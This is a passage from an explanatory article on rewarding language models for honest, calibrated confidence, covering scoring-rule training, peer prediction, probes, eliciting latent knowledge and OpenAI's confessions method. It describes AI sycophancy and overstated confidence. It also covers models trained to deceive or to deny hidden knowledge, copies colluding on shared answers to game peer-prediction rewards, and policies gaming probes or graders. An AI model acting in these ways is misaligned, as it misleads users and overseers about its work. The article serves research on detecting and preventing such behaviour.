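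RLCR changes both the reward and the prompt, which asks the model to analyse its doubts, so either could explain the improvement in calibration. When the researchers gave the correctness model the same prompt, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. An RLCR model told to skip the analysis had an error of 0.09. Most of the improvement therefore came from the reward.

A developer could instead train a second model to predict whether the first model's answers are right. On the maths problems this worked better than RLCR, and the second model rated right answers above wrong ones 78 per cent of the time. However, it requires running two large models. Outside maths it had no advantage over RLCR, and the rate was only 55 to 57 per cent.

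Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with two other models. Calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo 2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy on HotpotQA was again within a point of the correctness version.

### Rewarding the confidence alone

Another way to close the loophole is to reward the model only for its stated confidence. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) had the model write an answer, treated that answer as fixed, and then had the model state its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward used the logarithmic score, which is safe here because the model can no longer raise its reward by choosing a worse answer.

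On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, this cut the calibration error of Llama 3 8B from 0.35 to 0.02. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer got higher confidence in 86 per cent of pairs, up from 59 per cent. The two methods that Leng and colleagues designed to correct overconfidence in RLHF left the error at 0.33 and 0.36 on the same questions. The same weights produce the answers and the confidence, so training the confidence could have changed the answers, but accuracy moved by less than two percentage points in each of the five models tested.

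However, this training doesn't teach the model to answer better, so the developer needs a separate stage for that. Damani and colleagues tried this sequence by taking their correctness-trained model and training only its analysis and confidence, using the Brier score. Calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, but right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones only 53 per cent of the time, against 69 per cent for RLCR. They suggest that the correctness training had left a poor starting point, or that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other. The much better result on TriviaQA shows that training the confidence alone can work, at least when it doesn't directly follow correctness training.

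### A fixed payment for "I don't know"

A simpler reward doesn't require the model to state a probability. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The comparison reward gave −1 for everything except a right answer. When a GRPO group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the comparison reward gives them all the same score and so produces no update, while the three-way reward makes abstaining more likely.

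The reward for abstaining determines how confident a model must be for answering to be worthwhile. Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with three different rewards for abstaining on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave it retrieved documents. The last two columns below show the results scored with a penalty of 1 and of 3 for each wrong answer.

| Payment for abstaining | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
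|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a reward of zero for abstaining gives the best balance. But they judged the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same scoring used to train the zero-reward model. If a wrong answer loses three points instead of one, the model trained with a 0.5 reward for abstaining does best. A fixed reward therefore sets one level of caution for all users, who could each choose their own if the model stated an accurate probability.

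Training on abstention also teaches a model little about degrees of confidence. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer, and its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31. But the test was somewhat unfair, because they told the model never to abstain and then asked it for a confidence score, which it had never learned to give.

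### The cost in accuracy

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, found larger losses of accuracy from RLCR. They trained the same Qwen model on problems from the same maths collection and tested it on a broader set of maths benchmarks, including competition problems. RLCR lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points. A Llama model that had learned by imitating DeepSeek's R1 lost more than 7 points, falling from 59.5 to 52.1 per cent. The proof that greater accuracy always earns more reward applies to the best possible policy, which a training run of limited length may not reach.

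In their own method, RL-ARC, the model gives two confidence figures, one for its answer and one for the reasoning behind it. The reward is the RLCR reward minus a further penalty, which depends on the squared gap between the two figures if the answer is right and on the square of the confidence in the reasoning if it is wrong. On the distilled Llama, this reduced the loss of accuracy from 7 points to 3.

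| Method | What earns the reward | Compared with | Accuracy in the training domain | Result outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Damani and colleagues | Right answer, accurate confidence | Correctness reward | 72.9% → 72.7% | Calibration error 0.49 → 0.25 |
| RLCR, Lee and Lee | The same | Correctness reward | 56.9% → 54.8% | Calibration error 0.50 → 0.20 |
| RL-ARC, Lee and Lee | The same, with confidence in the reasoning | Correctness reward | 56.9% → 56.5% | Calibration error 0.50 → 0.16 |
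| Rewarding Doubt, Bani-Harouni and colleagues | Accurate confidence | Starting model | 63.1% → 63.1% | Calibration error 0.45 → 0.11 on medical questions, 0.28 → 0.29 on common-sense questions |
| TruthRL, Wei and colleagues | Right answer, or abstaining instead of an error | Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% → 56.6% | Wrong answers 50% → 19%, accuracy 50% → 40% |

The rows for RLCR and RL-ARC use Qwen2.5-7B trained on maths, and the other two use Llama models.

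TruthRL's loss of accuracy is partly intended, because a model that abstains gives up some lucky guesses. On the three datasets outside its training, it abstained on about 41 per cent of the questions, while the comparison model answered practically all of them. Accuracy fell by about 9 points, so roughly a fifth of the answers TruthRL withheld would have been right. If a model should answer only when it is at least 50 per cent likely to be right, these abstentions were worth the lost accuracy.

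RL-ARC's lower calibration error is harder to interpret because its reward is not quite proper. If both extra penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 60 per cent chance of being right gets the highest expected reward by stating about 48 per cent confidence. With weights of 0.1, it does best by stating 59 per cent. A small push towards understatement lowers calibration error in a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar questions, even if the model gets no better at spotting its mistakes. This fits the results for Qwen2.5 outside maths, where right answers got higher confidence than wrong ones 54 per cent of the time with both RLCR and RL-ARC. With the newer Qwen3-8B, though, the figure rose from 66 per cent with RLCR to 69 per cent with RL-ARC.

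The RLCR formula itself may be one source of lost accuracy. The expected reward is p², so the incentive to improve is weak when p is small. Raising the chance of success from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.05 to the expected reward for correctness but less than 0.01 to the expected RLCR reward. Similarly, a rare right answer given with 5 per cent confidence receives about 0.10 instead of 1, so training does less to reinforce success on a hard problem. Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, as GRPO normally does, would largely undo this effect, but Damani and colleagues removed that step.

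Their proof also covers a larger bonus for correctness, which suggests a remedy. With a bonus of 2, the expected reward is p + p², and raising p from 5 to 10 per cent adds almost 0.06. Reporting honest confidence still maximises the expected reward, since the bonus doesn't depend on q. However, calibration then accounts for a smaller part of the reward. Their experiments used a bonus of 1 throughout, so it's unclear how much a larger one would help.

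### Knowing the question or knowing the answer

A model could earn much of this reward by learning how often it succeeds at each type of question. It might state 20 per cent confidence on questions about obscure prizes and 90 per cent on school arithmetic, with no information about whether the particular answer it has just given is right. Its confidence would look well calibrated on familiar types of question, but those figures wouldn't help a user identify the one arithmetic answer in ten that is wrong.

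In the HotpotQA training, the model could use a shortcut of this kind by checking whether the necessary paragraphs were there. On test questions with paragraphs missing, as in training, the RLCR model gave right answers higher confidence than wrong ones 80 per cent of the time. When both paragraphs were always present, the figure fell to 69 per cent. Only some of its skill therefore came from noticing missing text.

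Results on individual datasets also suggest that the model's confidence is partly generic. It got 12 per cent of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions right, with a calibration error of 0.34, and 91 per cent of CommonsenseQA's questions, with an error of 0.30. If it was mostly overconfident on SimpleQA and underconfident on CommonsenseQA, its average confidence would have been about 46 per cent and 61 per cent respectively. Its confidence was then lower on the harder test, but by only 15 points, while its accuracy was 79 points lower. The correctness model had a smaller error on CommonsenseQA, 0.09, only because it nearly always reports near-certainty and the questions are easy.

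An experiment on voting provides better evidence for self-knowledge. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times and chose the most common answer. Accuracy improved when they weighted each vote by its stated confidence. The weights would make no difference if the model gave the same confidence to every answer to a question, so its confidence must contain some information about the particular answer. The stated confidence also varied more between fresh solutions to a question than between repeated assessments of one solution.

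This knowledge weakens on unfamiliar questions. A model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers should total no more than 100 per cent. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100 per cent on HotpotQA but higher on other datasets, although the correctness model's were higher still.

Training a model to abstain on some questions doesn't have to make it abstain indiscriminately on others. Wei and colleagues tested their CRAG-trained models on school maths. The model trained with the three-way reward abstained on under 3 per cent of the problems and got 85 per cent right. Another model had learned by imitation to write "I don't know" for training questions that it had failed in all of 256 attempts. It abstained on 91 per cent of the maths problems, although the starting model could solve most of them.

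### What a number leaves out

A user who is told that a patch has a 60 per cent chance of being right knows to check it, but not where to look. The agent could save the user an hour of checking by adding "The bug report does not cover empty files, so I guessed", but a scoring rule gives it no direct reason to do so.

RLCR offers a partial answer, because the model writes its analysis before it states a confidence. An analysis that finds a real weakness can lead to a more accurate confidence, so training can indirectly reinforce that analysis. The analyses contain useful information, since classifiers with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters were better at predicting whether an answer was correct when they could read one, though a classifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well without it.

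But the reward depends only on the confidence score, and a vague analysis may be enough to get that right. In maths, the analyses stayed generic. One problem asked how many different films five friends had seen. The model answered 71 instead of 63 because it failed to subtract films that only some of the friends had watched together. Its analysis focused on an ambiguity in the problem's wording, so a user who followed it would have looked for the error in the wrong place.

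Damani and colleagues got more specific analyses from the model by first training it on 500 examples written by DeepSeek-R1. In maths, the share of pairs in which the right answer got higher confidence than the wrong one rose from 67 to 78 per cent, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. On non-maths questions, the model often worked out the right answer and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer space. A line in the prompt warning against this brought accuracy back to 49.8 per cent.

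### The need for an answer key

All these rewards require a known right answer, or at least a way to check the model's answer. Strictly, the model learns to predict whether the checker will accept its answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a trivia answer as right if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so the model's confidence was its estimated chance of passing that test. For the coding agent, "60 per cent sure" would come to mean a 60 per cent chance of passing the hidden tests. If one in ten passing patches still fails on empty files, the user's chance of getting a working patch is 54 per cent, and further training on the same reward wouldn't reveal the difference.

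Developers can score a model's confidence on future events by having it state a probability and applying the Brier or logarithmic score once the outcome is known, as Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*. Using past events avoids the wait, but their outcomes may have appeared in the model's pretraining data, in which case its confidence reflects recall rather than forecasting ability.

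When answers can't be checked exactly, Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest having another language model, or a reward model trained on human preferences, judge them. The stated confidence would then track the judge's verdicts. If the judge gives higher scores to answers that sound confident, as the reward models in earlier experiments did, the model being trained would learn to state the most confidence in the answers that sound most certain.

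## Reports that nobody can check

A scoring rule needs an outcome to compare with the stated confidence. Suppose a model reads a long mathematical proof and its activations contain a signal that some step doesn't follow, although the model can't identify the step. If checking the proof is impractical, the developer has no outcome to score a warning against. Economists have worked out when a listener should believe a warning like this, and have designed several ways of paying for it.

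### Hard and soft information

*Information Production and Capital Allocation* (Stein, 2000) separates hard from soft information by whether a third party can check it. A loan officer's belief that a company's president is honest and prudent is soft, because the officer can't document it in a report to head office.

Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, instead emphasise form, defining hard information as quantitative, easy to store, and meaning the same thing whoever collects it. A model's statement that a proof is "73 per cent likely to contain a gap" falls into different categories under the two definitions, because it is numerical and easy to store but nobody else can verify it. Having a model express an impression as a percentage therefore doesn't make the impression easier to check.

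Stein's main concern is whether anyone will bother to gather soft information. He imagines a bank with two offices, each with two possible projects, and four units of capital to divide among them. Each project is equally likely to be good or bad. Say that a good project returns 10 on one unit of capital and 16 on two, while a bad one returns 2 on one unit. Stein's formulas then give the bank's expected return:

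| Who knows which projects are good | Who allocates the capital | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Each project gets one unit | 24 |
| Each officer knows the local projects | Each officer controls two units | 28 |
| Head office knows everything | Head office | 29 |

Giving the officers control achieves most of the possible gain. If head office keeps control, it can't rely on what officers say, because in Stein's model they always want more capital and so describe every project as good. Head office may also move the money elsewhere, which wastes an officer's research, so officers do less of it. When officers can prove what they know, they have a strong reason to investigate, but they also spend too much time writing reports.

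A developer could similarly let the coding agent act on its own doubts and reward only the result. The agent could decide, for instance, how much of its budget to use for extra tests, without having to convince anyone that its soft information is accurate. But this works only if the developer can measure the result, and it doesn't warn the user about remaining doubts. Requiring written evidence for every concern has the drawback that Stein predicts for hierarchies, because the agent may document many routine checks and omit a suspicion that it can't support.

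### What costless messages can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed messages from an informed sender to a receiver whose decision affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and the receiver can't check them. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval contains the truth.

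In the standard example, the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here, it can be the coding agent's estimate of the chance that its patch is right. The user receives a message from the agent and decides how much to trust the patch. The best level of trust for the user equals the estimate, while the best level for the agent is higher by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the level the user chooses and the level that is best for that side.

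An agent with b = 0.05 would report 65 per cent when its estimate was 60, if the user took reports at face value. A user who knew this would subtract 5 points, which would lead the agent to add 10, and so on. This rules out exact reports but still allows coarse ones, which give only an interval. An agent whose estimate falls on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the levels of trust that the two messages produce. Those levels are the midpoints of the intervals, and the agent's preferred level is b above the boundary, so the upper interval must be 4b longer than the lower one.

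The lengths must add up to 1, so N intervals can fit only if

2·N·(N − 1)·b < 1

With b = 0.05, three intervals satisfy this condition and four don't. The agent can effectively convey "below 13 per cent", "13 to 47 per cent" or "above 47 per cent", to which the user responds with trust of 7, 30 or 73 per cent. Larger biases leave room for fewer messages:

| Bias | Most messages possible | User's typical error (root mean square) |
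|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 6 points |
| 0.05 | 3 | 13 points |
| 0.10 | 2 | 18 points |
| 0.25 | 1 | 29 points |

When the agent's bias is 0.25, its single message conveys nothing, so the user might as well ignore it. The agent also loses from its own bias. At b = 0.05, its average squared loss is 0.018 in the three-message equilibrium, but it would be 0.0025 if the agent could commit to reporting exactly.

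Messages are more precise when the estimate is low, because the bias is upwards. A user can learn that a patch is almost certainly wrong, but can't tell an estimate of 50 per cent from one of 95 per cent. There is also always an equilibrium in which the user ignores every message and the agent has no reason to make them meaningful.

### What bias means for a policy

A policy's reward can bias its reports even though the policy may not want anything from the user. The bias, b, is the gap between the level of trust that earns the policy the most reward and the level the user would choose if they had the policy's information. The gap might be small if raters slightly prefer an assured answer to an accurately hedged one. If the reward rises with trust at every level, cheap talk can't convey any information, because the phrase that produces the most trust always earns the most reward. The uncorrected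 reward models in Leng and colleagues' experiment came close to this case, and the model trained on them seemed to state nearly 100 per cent confidence in everything.

If the report doesn't affect the reward, there is no such gap, but there is also no pressure on the policy to keep its reports accurate.

The theory also assumes that the receiver knows the bias and that both sides adjust until neither can gain by changing again. A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains against it, and many users take a model's statements at face value. A policy can therefore mislead its users more than it could in equilibrium.

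A released model doesn't adjust to its users' corrections unless the developer trains it further. If it overstates its confidence by 5 points on questions with known answers, the developer can subtract 5 points from its reports on other questions, and the model won't inflate them further in response. This doesn't help if the model always states 100 per cent, because its reports then don't distinguish more certain answers from less certain ones. It also fails if the bias is different on questions that nobody can check.

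Some information isn't cheap talk because the sender can withhold it but can't falsify it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes models of such verifiable disclosure as the other main branch of the theory. The coding agent's log of commands is verifiable in this way if the agent can't edit it. If the agent could easily have attached a log of a successful test on empty files and didn't, the user has reason to suspect that the test failed or that the agent never ran it. The agent has no such record to attach for its sense that the bug report is misleading.

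### Agreeing with the grader

When developers can't check an AI system's work, they often ask a person or another model for an opinion of it. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that employees judged by opinion have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's view, because the firm needs to reward effort but its only evidence of effort is a subjective evaluation.

Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* gives a simple version of the model. A boss wants to know a number and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can work to get a better estimate, and the boss rewards the employee for coming close to the boss's own. This encourages useful work as long as the employee knows nothing about the boss's estimate. An employee who can find out that estimate will do better by trying to match it than by trying to get the number right.

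The same can happen with a model that reviews proofs. Suppose it puts the chance of a gap at 80 per cent, and a grader who skims the proof reaches the right verdict 70 per cent of the time. The model scores 1 if its verdict matches the grader's and 0 otherwise. Reporting a gap scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 on average, and reporting no gap scores 0.38. The model therefore does best by giving its real opinion, even though the grader is often wrong.

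But if the prompt includes the remark "I've checked this and it looks fine", and the grader almost always agrees with that remark, the model earns close to 1 by reporting no gap, so its 80 per cent estimate no longer affects its best answer. Researchers call the resulting behaviour sycophancy.

A poor grader can have the same effect without revealing an opinion. If the grader finds only 20 per cent of real gaps and reports a false one in 5 per cent of sound proofs, a report of a gap matches the grader's verdict only 17 per cent of the time. Some evidence suggests that this matters for human graders. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found that people with limited time became more likely to approve a model's wrong answers after the model was trained with RLHF.

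Overcoming Bias objects that bosses in Prendergast's model should hide their opinion until the last possible moment and keep employees from comparing notes, while the bosses of real yes-men do the opposite. The blog attributes this to the bosses' own superiors, who judge bosses partly by whether their subordinates agree with them.

In AI training, hiding the grader's opinion is practical when the grader is a person, because the developer can remove the grader's views from the prompt and collect the verdict separately. It's much harder when the grader is another language model. The model being trained may have been pretrained on most of the same text, or may be a copy of the grader, so it can predict the verdict without any hint. A reward model also resembles the boss who has a boss, since its developers trained it to match human raters' judgments.

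Prendergast concluded that firms may sometimes do best to avoid incentive contracts so that workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) disagree. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, can induce a worker both to make the effort and to report truthfully. If so, the conflict between incentives and honesty comes from the form of the contract rather than from the fact that nobody can check the report. However, their proof concerns a worker who understands the contract, and a policy would have to learn the same behaviour through training updates.

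### Checking a sample later

A report that nobody can check today may be checkable later or at great expense. A developer could pay mathematicians to examine one proof in fifty, or wait for users to find faults in a sample of patches. It could then score the model's reports on those cases and use the scores to train the model.

Random audits can replace checking every report, as the earlier calculation showed, but only if the audited cases are like the rest. Suppose the mathematicians draw proofs at random but can't settle any longer than a hundred pages. The training data will contain only shorter proofs, even though the draw was random. The policy might learn to report gaps accurately in shorter proofs and to give the reassuring answer in longer ones.

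Acting on a warning can also prevent the developer from scoring it. If the user discards a patch because the agent doubted it, nobody learns whether the patch would have worked. The developer can sometimes find out by running rejected patches on a separate copy of the software.

An agent should get more reward for a failed patch it warned about than for one it didn't, but less than for a working patch. If the rewards for a working patch and a failed patch with a warning were equal, the agent could get the full reward by writing a bad patch and warning about it.

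### Paying for reports that predict other reports

Economists have also designed payments for reports that nobody will ever check. They do this by comparing one person's report with the reports of others who looked at the same thing. Simply paying people when their reports agree doesn't work.

Suppose one proof in ten has a gap, and two reviewers independently examine each proof, each correctly judging whether it has a gap 80 per cent of the time. In 100 proofs, a reviewer will on average see 8 real gaps and 18 that aren't there. A reviewer who sees a gap should therefore expect the other to see one only 38 per cent of the time. If the payment is 1 for agreeing and 0 otherwise, the reviewer can expect a higher payment by not reporting the gap.

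Peer prediction pays a reviewer for making the other's report easier to predict. One version uses the payment

ln(chance of the other's report, given yours) − ln(chance of the other's report)

When one reviewer reports a gap, the predicted chance that the other reviewer also reports one rises from 26 to 38 per cent. The first reviewer scores 0.39 if the other does report a gap and −0.18 if not. A reviewer who reports no gap scores 0.06 if the other agrees and −0.18 if not. The higher score for matching on the rarer answer corrects the bias towards the common one.

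This payment requires someone to know the probabilities. In 2004, the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a method, the Bayesian truth serum, that gets them from the reviewers themselves. Each person in a large group gives an answer and predicts how many of the others will give each answer. Each person earns the logarithm of their answer's actual share divided by its predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted earn more. A separate payment rewards accurate predictions.

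In the example, reviewers who saw a gap predict that 38 per cent will report one, and the others predict 22 per cent. If the proof does have a gap, 80 per cent of the group report it, against an average prediction of 34 per cent (a geometric mean), and the answer earns ln(0.80 ÷ 0.34) = 0.85. Here are the expected payments under all three schemes when everyone else is honest:

| Reviewer saw | Reviewer reports | Simple agreement | Peer prediction | Truth serum |
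|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap | A gap | 0.38 | 0.037 | 0.13 |
| A gap | No gap | 0.62 | −0.036 | −0.31 |
| No gap | A gap | 0.22 | −0.060 | −0.17 |
| No gap | No gap | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.04 |

Peer prediction and the truth serum both make the honest report the better choice in each case. Under the truth serum, someone who sees a gap does best to report it even if they think it is probably a false alarm.

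Lehmann (2024) reviews the many methods that followed Prelec's and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and use. This advantage matters less for a policy, which can learn from the reward without understanding the rule. The larger difficulties arise when the reviewers aren't honest and independent.

### Uninformative agreement and shared errors

If both reviewers always report no gap, neither can gain by changing alone. A simple agreement rule then gives a reward of 1 every time, compared with an average of 0.68 for honest reviewers, so it rewards uninformative reports more than honest ones. Peer prediction gives no reward for always reporting no gap, because a report that never changes doesn't help to predict anything. It gives honest reviewers an average reward of 0.013.

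That protection works only if whoever calculates the probabilities notices that the reports have become uninformative. If they keep using the old probabilities, two reviewers who both report a gap in every proof earn 0.39 each time, nearly thirty times the average for honest reporting.

Peer prediction also can't distinguish agreement about the truth from agreement about a shared mistake, which is a problem when the reviewers are copies of one model. If the two reviewers always get the same impression, right or wrong, they are still right only 80 per cent of the time. But each one's impression can now be predicted perfectly from the other's, so the average payment rises from 0.013 to 0.57.

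The models could also agree on something irrelevant, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a proof actually has a gap. If half the proofs use induction and both models always recognise it, they could score 0.69 per proof by reporting a "gap" exactly when a proof uses induction.

### Peer prediction with language models

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used peer prediction to train a language model without an answer key. Their method needs several participant models to answer the same question, and a separate "expert" model to calculate how much one participant's answer raises the probability of another's. The expert doesn't judge which answer is right, so it can be much weaker than the participants.

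This can work because someone who understands a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who doesn't understand it can't predict a better answer. A more informed answer should therefore be more useful for predicting the other answers.

The researchers first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then had four copies of the original model, one of them instructed to deceive, answer questions from a collection of 37,079 in 85 subjects. The expert was SmolLM, which has only 135 million parameters. The researchers used its scores to build 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, then used DPO to train the model trained on deceptive answers to prefer the high-scoring ones. They used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

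Training recovered most of the lost accuracy. It did better than the same training with a conventional judge model, which rates each answer directly, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. This is encouraging for soft information because it suggests that a model trained to lie still has the knowledge to answer truthfully, and that a far weaker model can help bring it out.

Qiu and colleagues also gave copies of one model different instructions and tested how well the scores distinguished honest answers from deceptive ones. Conventional judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times, and in these tests it improved as the gap widened. On the full set of questions, comparing two 8-billion-parameter models with peer prediction took 20 to 80 hours on a graphics processor,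 while judging one such model conventionally took 10 to 30 hours.

These experiments don't test the hardest cases for peer prediction. In the training experiment, three of the four copies were honest and one was deceptive, so an answer that resembled the majority's was usually honest. If all four had shared a misconception, the reward would have favoured it. The "deceptive" models were also following an instruction to give false answers, which may be easier to detect than doubts that a model leaves out because raters prefer confidence.

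Training also used only answers collected in advance, so the policy couldn't try new answers, see which ones the expert rewarded and adapt, as it could in ordinary reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues describe the method as robust against optimization pressure, but a policy that keeps learning from a fixed expert could develop the kind of rewarded agreement described above.

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher reward. The proof only lets participants report their private answers or transform them, so it doesn't cover reporting some other shared feature, such as the use of induction. It also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A second theorem drops this assumption for large and diverse groups, and bounds how much a participant could gain by lying. With four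 possible answers, modest disagreement (a combined variability of 1 in the theorem's units), a maximum gain of 0.1 and 95 per cent certainty, it requires about 720 participants and 720 experts. The training experiment had four participants and one expert, so its success is evidence that the method works in practice but doesn't follow from the theorem. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems don't cover collusion, which they consider a challenging open problem.

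Peer prediction also has a mixed effect on abstention. "I don't know" earns about zero if it doesn't help to predict what the others will say, while an answer based on even a little information earns something, so abstaining can lower a participant's reward, as it can under binary grading. But when the same questions are too hard for everyone, one participant's "I don't know" helps to predict that others will say it too, and it earns a positive reward.

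Whether a flagged concern can be checked depends on whether another model could have the same concern. A second model that reads the bug report might also notice that it doesn't mention empty files, so the two models could confirm each other's warnings. But if a doubt arose only while the coding agent was writing its patch, nobody else is likely to have information about it unless the developer gives the other models the agent's full log.

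### Reading confidence from activations

Developers can also try to get soft information without relying on the model's report. In an early example, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic added a numerical output to a model and trained that output to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. The predictions partly generalized to new kinds of questions, but were less well calibrated on them.

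Using a more recent probe, Miao and Ungar found information about correctness that the model's stated confidence barely used. Probes are therefore attractive when a reward has distorted what a model says, because a preference for confident phrasing directly rewards changes to the text, not to the probe's reading. But training can also distort the internal signal, as preference training did in Mistral-7B.

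A probe also needs labelled examples, so the developer trains it on questions with known answers. If it then classifies an uncheckable proof as likely wrong, this may mean only that the proof resembles checkable ones that the model got wrong. Goel and colleagues' probes detected planted errors but not wrong answers, which shows how easily a probe's output can be misinterpreted.

If developers used a probe's reading as a reward, training would favour any change in the weights that improved the reading, including one that only moved the activations to where the probe gives the reading the developers want. The probe would then stop working while its readings seemed to improve.

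It is safer to keep the probe out of training and use it to choose which reports to audit. Suppose a probe flags 80 per cent of proofs with gaps and 20 per cent of sound ones. If one proof in ten has a gap, about 31 per cent of the flagged proofs will have one, roughly three times the rate in a random sample. The developer should still audit some unflagged proofs to learn which gaps the probe misses.

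### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, described the general problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. If a thief takes the diamond and holds a picture of it in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, though the system's internal state may contain the information that the diamond is gone. The developers want to train a "reporter" that uses this internal state to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

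Two very different reporters could do well in training. A direct translator gives the answer implied by the system's own information. A human simulator works out what a person looking at the available evidence would conclude, and says that. With proofs in place of the diamond, and people labelling the training examples, they would answer as follows:

| Proof | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
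|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | No gap | No gap | No gap |
| Obvious gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Subtle gap that people miss | No gap | Gap | No gap |

If the training set contains only sound proofs and obvious gaps, both reporters get the same reward, so the reward gives no reason to expect one rather than the other. Adding proofs with subtle gaps favours the human simulator, because people have labelled those proofs wrongly. If 2 per cent of the training proofs are mislabelled in this way, the direct translator scores 98 per cent and the human simulator 100 per cent. Better reviewers would reduce the number of subtle gaps, but some would remain as long as the system has information that no reviewer can obtain.

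The human simulator is a yes-man in Prendergast's sense, and its training rewards it for being one. Peer prediction wouldn't expose it either, because several models that all simulate the same human reviewer would predict each other's answers very well.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu looked for a training method that would produce the direct translator even in the worst case. For each proposal, they tried to think of a case where it would fail. For example, a developer could penalise complicated reporters, in the hope that translation is simpler than simulating a person. This fails if the system's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than simulating a person. They didn't claim that ordinary training would necessarily produce a human simulator, and whether it does may differ between models.

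Researchers have since tested weaker versions of the problem by planting the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes of the middle layers could usually recover the right answer, including on questions harder than those used to train the probes. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a fact, such as the user's sex, while denying that they had it. They could often reveal the secret by writing the opening words of the model's reply and letting it continue.

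Both results show that information can remain in a model that reports it falsely. But the researchers knew what they had hidden, so they could tell when a method had found it. If a probe detected no gap in a real proof that nobody could check, the developer would still have to decide whether the probe was reading the model's information about the proof or the model's prediction of what a reviewer would think.

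## Rewarding a separate report for honesty

A coding agent's patch and its remarks about the patch usually share one reward, so an admission that makes the work look worse can lower that reward. In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI proposed rewarding the two separately, in a method they call confessions. As OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains, the model first answers the user as usual. A system message then prompts it to report on that answer, and a separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone. That score doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

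### What the report contains

The report has three parts:

- a list of every instruction, constraint and objective, explicit or implied, that the answer should have satisfied
- an assessment of whether the answer satisfied each one
- any uncertainties, ambiguities or difficult judgement calls

The grader has no answer key and scores how complete the list is, how accurate the assessment is and how well the report covers the uncertainties.

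The coding agent might write in its report that the patch fixes the reported bug, that the agent never tested large files, and that it guessed how to handle empty ones. In the earlier examples, admissions like these earned no reward or lowered it. Here the grader gives credit for reporting uncertainties, and an admission can't lower the reward for the patch.

Crowding out remains, because the reward for the report depends only on what the report says. The agent still earns the most reward by skipping tests on large files and then honestly reporting that it skipped them. A developer could avoid this by letting the agent run more tests while it writes the report.

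Holmstrom and Milgrom suggested giving hard-to-measure tasks to a different worker, but another worker can't easily report an agent's doubts about its own work. With confessions, the same model does the task and reports on how it did it, and the report is rewarded separately. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the report to an anonymous tip line where a model can turn itself in, collect a reward for doing so and keep the reward for the original misbehaviour.

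Few employees would trust an employer who offered to reward honest reports separately, since an admission might come up at the next pay review. Training a policy this way doesn't require trust, because its updates depend only on the rewards it actually receives. But a model like the late o3 checkpoint, whose behavior depended on its beliefs about graders, might still leave admissions out of its report.

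The developer also has to avoid lowering the reward for patches whose reports admit cheating. Otherwise, training would favour patches that work, but also patches with tricks that the report leaves out. The developer can still use the reports to find and repair faulty tests, because a repaired test applies equally to every later patch, whatever its report admits.

### Why honesty might be the easiest way to earn the reward

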